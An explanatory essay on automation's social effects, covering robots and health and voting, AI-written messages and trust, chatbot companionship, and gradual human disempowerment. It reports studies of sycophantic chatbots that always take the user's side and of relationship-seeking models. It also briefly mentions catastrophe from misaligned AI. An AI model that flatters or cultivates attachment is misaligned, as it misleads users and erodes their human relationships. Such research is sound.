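Robots make factories safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020) found in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced work injuries in the United States by about 16%, and by 28% in manufacturing. ITIF (2025), an American policy institute, summarises a study of 15 industries in 18 European countries in which 10% more robots per worker was associated with about 2% fewer injuries and a very small drop in deaths at work.

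Outside the factory, however, Gihleb and colleagues found more deaths from drugs and alcohol, and more mental health problems, in American counties with higher exposure to robots. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) compared death rates across areas between 1993 and 2007. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers led to eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and four more per 100,000 women of that age. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, although the pattern varied by age and sex.

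Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien calculate in their research brief *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* that automation can account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period they studied. Other causes, such as the supply of opioids, would account for the remaining 88%. Their method measures effects on places rather than individuals, so it can't show whether the people who died had lost jobs themselves or were relatives or neighbours of people who had.

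Plant closures that do not involve robots have similar effects, which suggests that the loss of work causes the harm. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (2019) compared 29 American counties affected by the closure of a car plant with 83 that were not. The affected counties had lower rates of opioid deaths than the others before the closures, but higher rates two years afterwards.

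Overdose deaths rose less in counties with more social capital (networks of trust and membership) and in states with more generous public health insurance for the poor. If losing work makes people leave their clubs, as in Wisconsin, it may also weaken the protection those clubs provide. A second wave of automation could then do more harm than the first, although nobody has tested this.

The effects of robots on health may differ between countries. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) found that manufacturing workers in regions with more robots reported worse health and more chronic illness. The results for workers in other industries were mixed.

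### Voting

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 in areas where exposure to robots had grown more. The relationship held when they compared areas within the same state and accounted for trade and offshoring. They calculate that if exposure had not grown in the years just before the 2016 election, Hillary Clinton would have beaten Donald Trump in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so won the presidency.

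Frey and colleagues rightly advise caution about this calculation. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him could have decided the result. A comparison of areas also can't show who changed their vote. It could have been displaced workers, or neighbours who still had jobs and feared losing them.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. They reasoned that regional averages can hide the effects of automation, because it creates winners and losers within the same town. People's current jobs are also a poor guide to how automation affected them, because a welder replaced by a robot may now drive a van. For each voter, they therefore estimated which occupations a similar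 person would probably have had before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the voter's country was adopting robots.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and globalisation. An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also found that these people were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

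This can be reconciled with Marienthal, where people without work gave up on politics. Voting for a protest party takes much less effort than belonging to an organisation, so people can still do it after they have stopped taking part in organisations. Organisations may also affect which parties angry voters support. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig says he suspects that the response was right-wing partly because trade unions had declined. He was still collecting data to test this, and he stressed that automation is only one of many causes of the change in voting.

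### Where robots brought jobs or easier work

The social effects of automation differ between countries and periods, and seem to depend heavily on whether workers' next job is better or worse. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella cite research on Germany, where robots accounted for almost 23% of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Frey and colleagues point out that when machines replaced American telephone operators and dockworkers in the twentieth century, most workers could move into better-paid work. In Britain, by contrast, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%, and workers smashed machines.

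Studies of single firms are even more favourable. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* reviews research from Canada, France and Spain in which firms that bought robots went on to employ more people. The studies also found that employment fell at competitors without robots, so they are compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's results. For example, if a firm buys robots, wins orders from a rival in the same town and grows from 100 workers to 110 while the rival shrinks from 100 to 80, the town has ten fewer jobs overall.

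Italo Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots produce gains that governments can use to help those who lose out, whereas competition from imports ruined whole industrial districts.

Japanese nursing homes are a clearer success. According to Brookings, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots supported the staff instead of replacing them, and that fewer workers left. Care workers often quit because the work is physically hard, and manufacturers designed these robots to help with the heaviest parts, such as lifting patients out of bed. Many prefectures subsidised them. This is augmentation, because a person still looks after the patient and talks to her. If a care home used the robots to cut staff instead, its residents would lose some of their remaining human contact.

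### From factory robots to office work

It will take time to see whether AI has similar effects. The marriage study used 12 years of data and the mortality study used 15, while general AI models only came into wide use in 2023. Frey and colleagues needed only the four years between two elections, so effects on voting may be measurable first.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect on jobs or wages from information technology other than robots, so new office technology will not necessarily affect workers as robots do. They attribute the difference to robots taking over workers' tasks, while much other equipment makes workers more productive. AI does both, so its social effects should depend on how much of its use is automation.

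Office workers are also more spread out than car workers. A city with banks, hospitals and universities is unlikely to become another Marienthal, because those who lose work will live among people who still have it. That should protect shops and public services. Losing a job may be harder on the individual, though, since it is probably more shameful when the neighbours have kept theirs. Many office workers have savings, but these may not keep them involved in community life, since lost income explained little of the withdrawal from it in Wisconsin.

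AI could also affect families differently, because robots mostly replaced men and women do most clerical work. If AI lowered women's earnings but not men's, Becker's theory would predict more marriages, while Wilson's would predict little change. Evidence on AI's effects might therefore settle which theory is right, which evidence on robots could not do. Any gain in safety would be small, because desk work causes few injuries.

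If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people affected will be young adults who never get a first job. Studies that compare laid-off workers with everyone else leave out these young adults, because they had no job to lose. In Marienthal, Lazarsfeld noticed a similar effect among young people. Those who had served an apprenticeship had definite plans for the future, while the others spoke of it only in generalities.

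## How automated communication affects trust and contact

Machines can weaken social cohesion without taking anyone's job. They now write messages, choose what people read, answer questions and keep people company, and each of these can replace an exchange between two people. The parts of cohesion most at risk are people's contact with each other and their trust in what others say.

### Kamyshev's argument

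Pasha Kamyshev, who has worked for social media companies and search engines, described this danger in 2022 in a series of essays called *AI as a Civilizational Risk*. He argues that narrow AI systems could ruin a society before anyone builds a general one, and that systems which change people's behaviour are more dangerous than those that take over their work. The argument has roughly four steps:

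1. A company tunes a system to raise one number, such as the minutes that people spend on its site.
2. The company gets the benefit, while the costs, such as wasted time and needless quarrels, fall a little on everyone.
3. The system also pollutes signals. A message, review or phone call used to reveal something about its sender, but it reveals much less once a machine can produce it for almost nothing.
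4. People trust one another less. They then find it harder to agree on what such systems should be for, so developers fall back on numbers that are easy to measure.

In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6*, Kamyshev illustrates the first step with two kinds of website. Social media companies want users to stay as long as possible, and divisive posts help keep them there. Search companies count it as a success if a user quickly clicks a link and doesn't come back. Both use software to rank what people see, so much of the harm comes from the goal rather than the technology. As evidence, he notes that search engine use correlates with better brain function, and heavy passive use of social media with worse mental health. These correlations don't establish causation, since unhappy people may scroll more.

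### How a phone call loses its meaning

Unwanted phone calls are Kamyshev's clearest example of signal pollution. Suppose a household gets ten calls a week from unfamiliar numbers. Nine are calls it would want to answer, such as those from a clinic or a school, and one is a sales call. The household gains $1 from answering a wanted call and loses 50 cents in time and annoyance from answering a sales call. Then automatic dialling makes sales calls almost free to place.

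| | Wanted calls | Sales calls | Chance that a call is wanted | Average value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 9 | 1 | 90% | 85 cents |
| After automation | 9 | 21 | 30% | −5 cents |
| After some wanted callers give up | 3 | 21 | 12.5% | −31 cents |

Once sales calls are automated, answering the phone is no longer worthwhile. A clinic that is as honest as before can't reach its patients by phone, so it has to pay more to send letters. This leaves fewer useful calls, and people have even less reason to answer. A sales company can still profit if a handful of people in a million buy something.

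### Job applications written by AI

Employers can learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored job application because tailoring takes effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short proposal and a price. Most prices were between $30 and $250. Before language models came into wide use, a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it predicted who would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers would pay much less for it.

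Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. This is an extreme case, since real employers can look for other signals.

In April 2023 the same website gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so workers who had tailored their own letters lost much of their advantage. Employers paid more attention to reputation scores based on past work, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

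Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, so the job market kept working despite the loss of one signal. But newcomers have no work history to show. If other employers respond in the same way, AI-written applications will make it harder to get a first job while companies are also giving beginners' tasks to AI.

### Suspicion between people who write to each other

AI can also change how people judge each other in ordinary conversation. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. Some participants, chosen at random, could send short replies suggested by Google's software, and these replies made up about 14% of all messages. Afterwards, participants rated their partners and guessed how often their partners had used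 the suggestions.

People who suspected their partner of using AI rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them. Actual use had the opposite effect, probably because the suggested replies were friendlier. People were poor at guessing who used AI, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so some partners were rated lower for help they had never used.

The evidence that actually using AI helps is fairly solid because it comes from random assignment. Suspicion of AI use is only correlated with dislike, and the dislike may come first, since someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine is writing. If suspicion does cause dislike, each person who secretly uses AI gains from it but makes everyone a little more suspect, including people who write every word themselves.

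The experiment tested short replies between strangers, but people may mind AI involvement more when a message is personal. According to the review *Human 2.0?*, people see emotionally important messages as less authentic and trust them less if they believe AI was involved. They seem to object more to the sender's lack of effort than to AI itself. For example, a condolence letter may mean less to an aunt if her nephew had AI write it, even if it is more eloquent than one he could have written himself.

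### Asking a machine instead of other people

Programmers used to take their problems to Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to access, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet very useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The votes that posts received barely changed, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

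Stack Overflow users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI isn't the only cause. Weekly posts were already falling by about 7,000 a year before ChatGPT, and Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators. But if that earlier trend had continued, the site would still have had around 34,000 questions and answers a week in mid-2026.

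A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer at once, but the next person with the same problem can't read it, and people don't get to know each other by helping. This fits Kamyshev's pattern of concentrated benefits and spread-out harms.

Online communities with stronger social ties may be less affected by chatbots. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in programmers' groups on Reddit, a more sociable site, while questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply. They suggest that people went to Reddit partly for the company. Their data end in March 2023, when chatbots were much weaker, so it is unclear whether this difference lasted.

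People also ask colleagues and relatives fewer questions when they have a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the comparison group, one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely, but did not work noticeably more or less. Some described asking family members for recipes or working out ideas with colleagues.

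The reduction in loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. General well-being did not change. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished the study compared with 74% of the others, which could have distorted the comparison even though Zhao and colleagues adjusted for it. Oddly, people who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although those with older accounts did. Still, this is the most direct evidence that automating ordinary tasks can reduce human contact, because few participants had gone to AI for company.

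### Machines as company

The evidence that chatbot companions make people lonelier is weaker than it first appears. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their initial loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot (text or voice) and the topics, but participants decided how much to use it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

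Longer studies have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being, but only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. 404 Media describes a study of more than 2,000 people in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Both effects were similarly small.

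Randomized experiments on AI companionship have found little harm. In the largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was. The more relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and keener on AI company in future, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days, with no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships.

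Chatbots may be a poor substitute for people even if they do no direct harm. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need.

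Flattering chatbots may also make contact with other people less satisfying by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with an AI that always took their side rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral AI, though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, but companies have a reason to sell flattery, because 55% of another 500 people who tried three styles of AI wanted to continue with the flattering one.

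### How AI can help people communicate

AI can also bring people together. In Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, pairs with access to suggested replies exchanged messages about 10% faster. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a well-being app gained a stronger sense of belonging at their university, while a comparison group changed little. Companion chatbots may also ease loneliness. Participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) felt less lonely after each daily session, though loneliness also fell over the week in the group without a chatbot. A chatbot might do more for a housebound widower than it did for the students in the texting experiment, because university students are surrounded by possible friends.

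Software can also make signals more reliable. In the phone example, a filter that blocked 95% of sales calls and let every wanted call through would raise the chance that a call is wanted from 30% back to about 90%. Email remains usable largely because of such filters. Kamyshev proposes "defensive AI" that would warn people about hostile or manipulative content, although he expects it to be harder to build than the systems it defends against, because someone has to decide which influences are bad.

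Filters work best against messages that nobody wants. An AI-written cover letter may be accurate and polite, and the employer may want to read it. But it lacks evidence of the applicant's effort, and a filter can't restore that. Employers also can't reliably identify these letters because existing AI detectors are error-prone, according to Cui and colleagues.

### From individuals to societies

Adding up effects on individuals can misjudge the effect on a society. On Freelancer.com, access to the cover letter tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, although this estimate was fragile. Overall hiring did not change, so any such gain probably came at the expense of other applicants. Zhao and colleagues' experiment may instead understate the effect of giving up AI on contact, because participants gave it up while most of their friends presumably kept it. If everyone gave it up,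 people would have more questions for one another, and contact might increase more.

No experiment has shown that automated communication lowers trust across a whole country. Kamyshev nevertheless forecast effects on that scale, giving a 31% chance that Western civilisation would collapse through hyperinflation by 2033 and about a 3% chance that US life expectancy would fall to 65 by then. He thought elites who feel no solidarity with the public would print money at its expense, and that isolated and demoralised people would die younger.

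Neither had happened by December 2026. US inflation peaked at about 9% a year in 2022 and then fell, whereas hyperinflation usually means at least 50% a month. But if a 31% risk is spread evenly over 11 years, there is an 87% chance that the event doesn't happen in the first four (0.69^(4/11)). Its absence so far is therefore weak evidence against the first forecast, and even weaker evidence against the second, which Kamyshev thought had only a 3% chance.

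His shorter-term expectations have been less accurate. He wrote in 2022 that life expectancy over the next couple of years would be a significant sign of whether social decay was outpacing technology, and he expected more deaths from drugs and suicide. Official US figures show that life expectancy rose from about 76 years in 2021 to 79 in 2024, and overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024. These figures count against his view that the harm from narrow AI was already outweighing its benefits, but much of the recovery came from the end of the pandemic, so they don't show that people trust one another more.

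Life expectancy is a poor test of signal pollution because so many other things affect it. Surveys of trust would be a better test.

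## How people lose bargaining power when they are not needed

People who trust one another find it easier to act together, for example in a strike, but the employer also has to need their work. A hotel's cleaners can win higher wages because the hotel can't rent out its rooms without them. If robots could clean the rooms for the same money, the cleaners could be just as united and still not get a raise.

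Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer need people to take part. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026. The argument has roughly five steps:

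1. Economies, states and cultures have reliably served people's interests only because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent. (*Claim about history*)
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including making decisions, creating art and keeping others company. (*Prediction*)
3. Decision-makers who keep people in these roles will lose out to those who don't. (*Assumption about competition*)
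4. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. (*Feedback*)
5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. (*Conclusion*)

The word "only" makes step 1 a very strong claim. Rich countries support many people who will never work again, partly out of sympathy and partly because those people vote. If need is just one of several reasons institutions serve people, automation removes that reason and the outcome depends on how strong the others are.

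*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could lose any say in where civilisation is going even if they stayed numerous and prosperous. It adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this, and that the loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it.

### A state that lives on AI companies

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. Suppose a country taxes wages and AI companies' profits at 30%. The figures are invented:

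| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $900 billion | $200 billion |
| AI companies' profits | $20 billion | $3,000 billion |
| Tax revenue | $276 billion | $960 billion |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 98% | 6% |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 5% | $13.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers emigrate | $27 billion | $6 billion |
| Revenue lost if companies with a fifth of AI profits leave | $1.2 billion | $180 billion |

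If the better schools cost $10 billion a year, they pay for themselves before the change but not afterwards. The finance minister can then afford them more easily than before, but no longer has a financial reason to fund them. She also has a much stronger reason to listen to AI companies than to workers who threaten to leave.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their people's work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one.

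Norway's example suggests that existing institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. A government that must win elections needs votes as well as revenue, so it may still build schools even if it doesn't rely on taxing its citizens. The argument that people will lose bargaining power therefore depends on whether votes continue to influence what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could give states unprecedented influence over what citizens think and do, which would make it harder for voters to organise.

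### Who would hold the power instead

Tom Davidson accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI did earn wages, people could tax those wages. People with money would also decide which films and ideas sell, no matter how many of them AI produced. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have the means and the motive to avoid losing control.

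Davidson expects a small number of people to end up with power, unless AI systems are *misaligned*, meaning they don't reliably do what the people responsible for them want. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

There are replies to each of his points. Ownership protects people only while the state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but only if someone needs her work. Culture also shapes what people want to buy, so whoever produces most of it influences demand. As for leaders, Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But British kings noticed that they were losing power and resisted. One was executed and another was deposed, which suggests that today's leaders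 would also see the danger and fight.

Davidson's correction makes little difference to most people. A cleaner with no influence is no better off because a few hundred shareholders still have some. The correction matters more for policy, because preventing a small group from taking control requires different measures from keeping AI systems under human control. Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good, because well-aligned systems might govern better than selfish and incompetent people do. Even if they did, citizens would still need a way to take those decisions back.

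### The Turing Trap

Step 3 says that competition punishes whoever keeps people in their roles. Employers may also replace people when it would be more valuable to help them do something new. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, explains why three groups lean towards replacement:

- **Researchers** like to copy human abilities, because they already know that the task is possible and useful.
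- **Managers** can swap a machine into one task, measure the saving and leave the rest of the business alone. Reinventing the business is harder.
- **Governments** often tax work more heavily than capital. Of two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, the first brings in payroll and income taxes as well as corporate tax. If these took 30% of an average salary of $80,000, they would come to $24 million a year.

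The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that replacing workers with machines weakens them by changing who owns the knowledge their work requires. A mechanic carries her knowledge in her head, and her employer can't buy it from her outright, so he has to pay her and listen to her. Once a machine has learned what she knows, the company can own that knowledge and copy it. Society could still share the proceeds with her, but she would be in a weak position to object if it stopped. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power have no way to improve their situation.

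He cites free trade as a warning. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out. The winners became more powerful and did not compensate those workers, and the resulting anger helped bring back tariffs.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If the ancient Greeks had built machines to do every job that existed then, they would have had unlimited clay pots but nothing like modern medicine. Most value since then has come from new goods, and about 60% of workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022. The Greek machines in the example could only repeat existing work, but AI increasingly does research, so automation can produce new goods too. His point about bargaining power doesn't depend on which approach creates more wealth.

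Augmentation may not keep people in charge either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents. Suppose an editor lets an AI model choose most of her stories and so publishes twice as fast as her rivals. Her newspaper may come to reflect values that no human newsroom would have chosen, and her rivals will have to copy her method or lose their readers.

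### Why workers who still have jobs stay out of the fight

If losing work weakens people's position, those who still have jobs should help those who have lost theirs while their own strikes are still effective. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built a mathematical model of why people with jobs often don't help.

In the model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people work, and the other wants to let it replace them. The first is split into *m* parts and the second into *n* parts, and they fight a series of battles, which could be lawsuits or contract negotiations. Whoever wins a battle advances one step into the other's territory. The first movement wins the conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won.

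Dividing a movement makes each part weaker. If the side in favour of replacement is *s* times as strong overall, the first movement's chance of winning a battle is

*p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)*

and its chance of winning the whole conflict, with *x = sm/n*, is

*q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)*

or *m/(m + n)* if *x* is exactly 1. For an opponent that is twice as strong and has four parts, this gives:

| Parts in the workers' movement | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
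|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 33% | 6% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.4% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent. Splitting up may be better against a weak opponent, because a movement with more parts can survive more defeats. If the opponent in this example were only half as strong as the workers, the workers would have a 95% chance of success if they split into three parts and an 88% chance if they stayed united.

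Each member then decides whether to support greater unity, which costs her *c* now and brings her a benefit *b* in every later period if her side wins. A single member can veto the alliance. With a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less she cares about later periods, she supports it if

*(b/c) × (increase in q) / (eʳ − 1) > 1*

Suppose the movement in the table has two parts and could become one, so its chance of winning would rise by about 18 percentage points. An accountant whose job is still safe would have to give up $1,000 to support striking illustrators. Victory is worth $1,000 a year to her, and she discounts the future at 5% a year, so the total benefit of winning is $20,000. Her expected gain from unity is about $3,660, and she should join. Park and Tegmark identify five reasons why she might not:

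| Reason | What she believes or feels | Expected gain from unity |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | She discounts the future at 50% a year | $366 |
| Naivety | She thinks victory is worth only $200 a year to her | $731 |
| Collaborationism | She expects to gain if AI replaces workers | Negative |
| Defeatism | She thinks the other side is 20 times as strong | $24 |
| Complacency | She thinks the other side is only a tenth as strong | −$450 |

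In every case the accountant refuses, and her refusal alone stops the alliance. Warnings about AI can therefore backfire. Learning how strong the other side is may make her less complacent, but if she hears that replacement is inevitable, she may become defeatist and do just as little.

Park and Tegmark's main example is digital artists, many of whom heard in 2022 that the threat from image generators was exaggerated and decided to wait. Within a year the generators had improved greatly. Park and Tegmark also quote industry leaders whose statements would encourage each of the five attitudes, but accept that the quotations don't prove the leaders intended to divide anyone. These examples were chosen to fit the model, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The veto is unrealistic for a union that decides by majority vote. The word "collaborationism" also hides a real disagreement, since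 someone who badly needs cheaper medical care may be right to expect to gain from automation.

Weak hiring makes solidarity harder in a way the model leaves out. Graduates who never get a first job have no colleagues to strike with, whereas laid-off illustrators know who else was laid off and who employed them. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* also predicts that displacement by AI will make organising workers harder, though more necessary.

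### Whether people would put up with it

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people are unlikely to accept losing power without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He describes several social processes that could interrupt or reverse the decline.

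People act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If enough voters blame AI for layoffs, they may turn against it whether or not it was the cause. Workers have organised against machines before. English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of those affected by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union may soften job losses, and China may control AI more tightly. Close relationships with AI could also divide people, as some would defend the systems they had grown attached to and others would resent being steered by them.

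Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This point could come before any technical breakthrough and might even prevent one.

This is a good objection to a smooth decline, but a weaker one to the conclusion. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička himself says that governments may suppress unrest and so strengthen the existing order. He also says that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before a revolt. National differences help only if the more cautious countries can withstand falling behind, which returns to the assumption in step 3.

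The timing of resistance matters because workers have more to bargain with before they lose their jobs. In Marienthal, people who had already lost their work left political organisations. Yet in Park and Tegmark's model, people who still have jobs but fear losing them tend to wait.

Davidson thinks a slow process gives society time to understand the problem and respond to it, with AI's help. He is probably right that people will have time to understand it. But their ability to respond depends on how much influence they still have when they agree that something is wrong.

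### Living well without work

Mechanize aims to automate all valuable work, and its founders defend that goal in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become much richer, because people also receive pensions, rent, investment income and welfare payments.

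Their historical comparison is child labour. Families once needed their children's work, but as machines made them richer, they sent the children to school instead, and governments later outlawed most child labour. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. The founders also point to Qatar, where citizens make up only about 6% of the workforce but can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, AI would do the work that migrants do in Qatar.

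They calculate that if the American economy and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. This is plausible, since paying about 270 million adults that much would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, or 13% of an economy ten times today's roughly $30 trillion.

It is much less certain that anyone would keep paying people who don't work. Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich have little political power, since they would otherwise have abolished progressive taxes long ago. But this evidence comes from a period when the rich needed other people's work. Qatar shows that people can live well on income they did not earn, though its citizens have little power over their rulers and its migrant workers have even less. The history of child labour supports Barnett and colleagues better, because children gained even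 though they had no votes and could hardly strike. But their parents had influence and cared about them, and it isn't clear who would look after the interests of adults without work.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) offer some support for part of this argument. They find that as machines generate more income and human labour loses value, it becomes optimal to phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. The result shows what a well-run society should do once it has suitable institutions, but not that those in control would set them up.

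Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, responds to Mechanize in his essay *AI & Jobs*. He distinguishes three views of why societies share wealth. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy exist because workers could otherwise strike or revolt, so they would disappear once that threat did. On the "deep utopia" view, which he attributes to Mechanize, people want to share and will do so once there is enough. Leicht holds a "thick veneer" view, in which habits and laws would keep wealth shared for years after full automation and then slowly decay.

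He expects support for welfare to decay because people support it partly because they think they might need it themselves. Someone who owns AI companies, and whose children will too, has no such reason to support people who have never worked. Low cost would not protect the payments either, since the United States cut foreign aid even though it was a small expense for a very rich country. By the time welfare was cut, people without work could not reverse the cuts by striking or boycotting.

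Leicht's account fits what is known about institutions better than either extreme does. But it is harder to test, because a decade of generous payments would be consistent with both his view and Mechanize's. He doubts that AI is heading for full automation, but if it is, he wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt. He prefers building better institutions to slowing AI down, and warns that companies that move too fast will provoke a backlash that stops them.

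### How much automation each effect needs

These arguments often treat a society that has automated some work as if it had automated nearly everything. The effects need different amounts of automation:

| Effect | Work that machines must be able to do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation can no longer strike effectively | Most of that occupation's tasks | Employers have no other use for them |
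| A company owns what its workers used to know | The tasks that use this knowledge | The company can train AI on their work |
| Unaffected workers stay out of the fight | Some occupations but not others | They must pay to help |
| The state gets most of its revenue from AI companies | Most paid work | The state can tax the profits |
| A general strike fails | Nearly all essential work, including physical work | Owners are willing to do without people |
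| Rulers can ignore mass protest | Nearly everything, including policing and war | Elections and courts have lost their force |
| People live comfortably without wages | Nearly all work | Someone keeps paying them |

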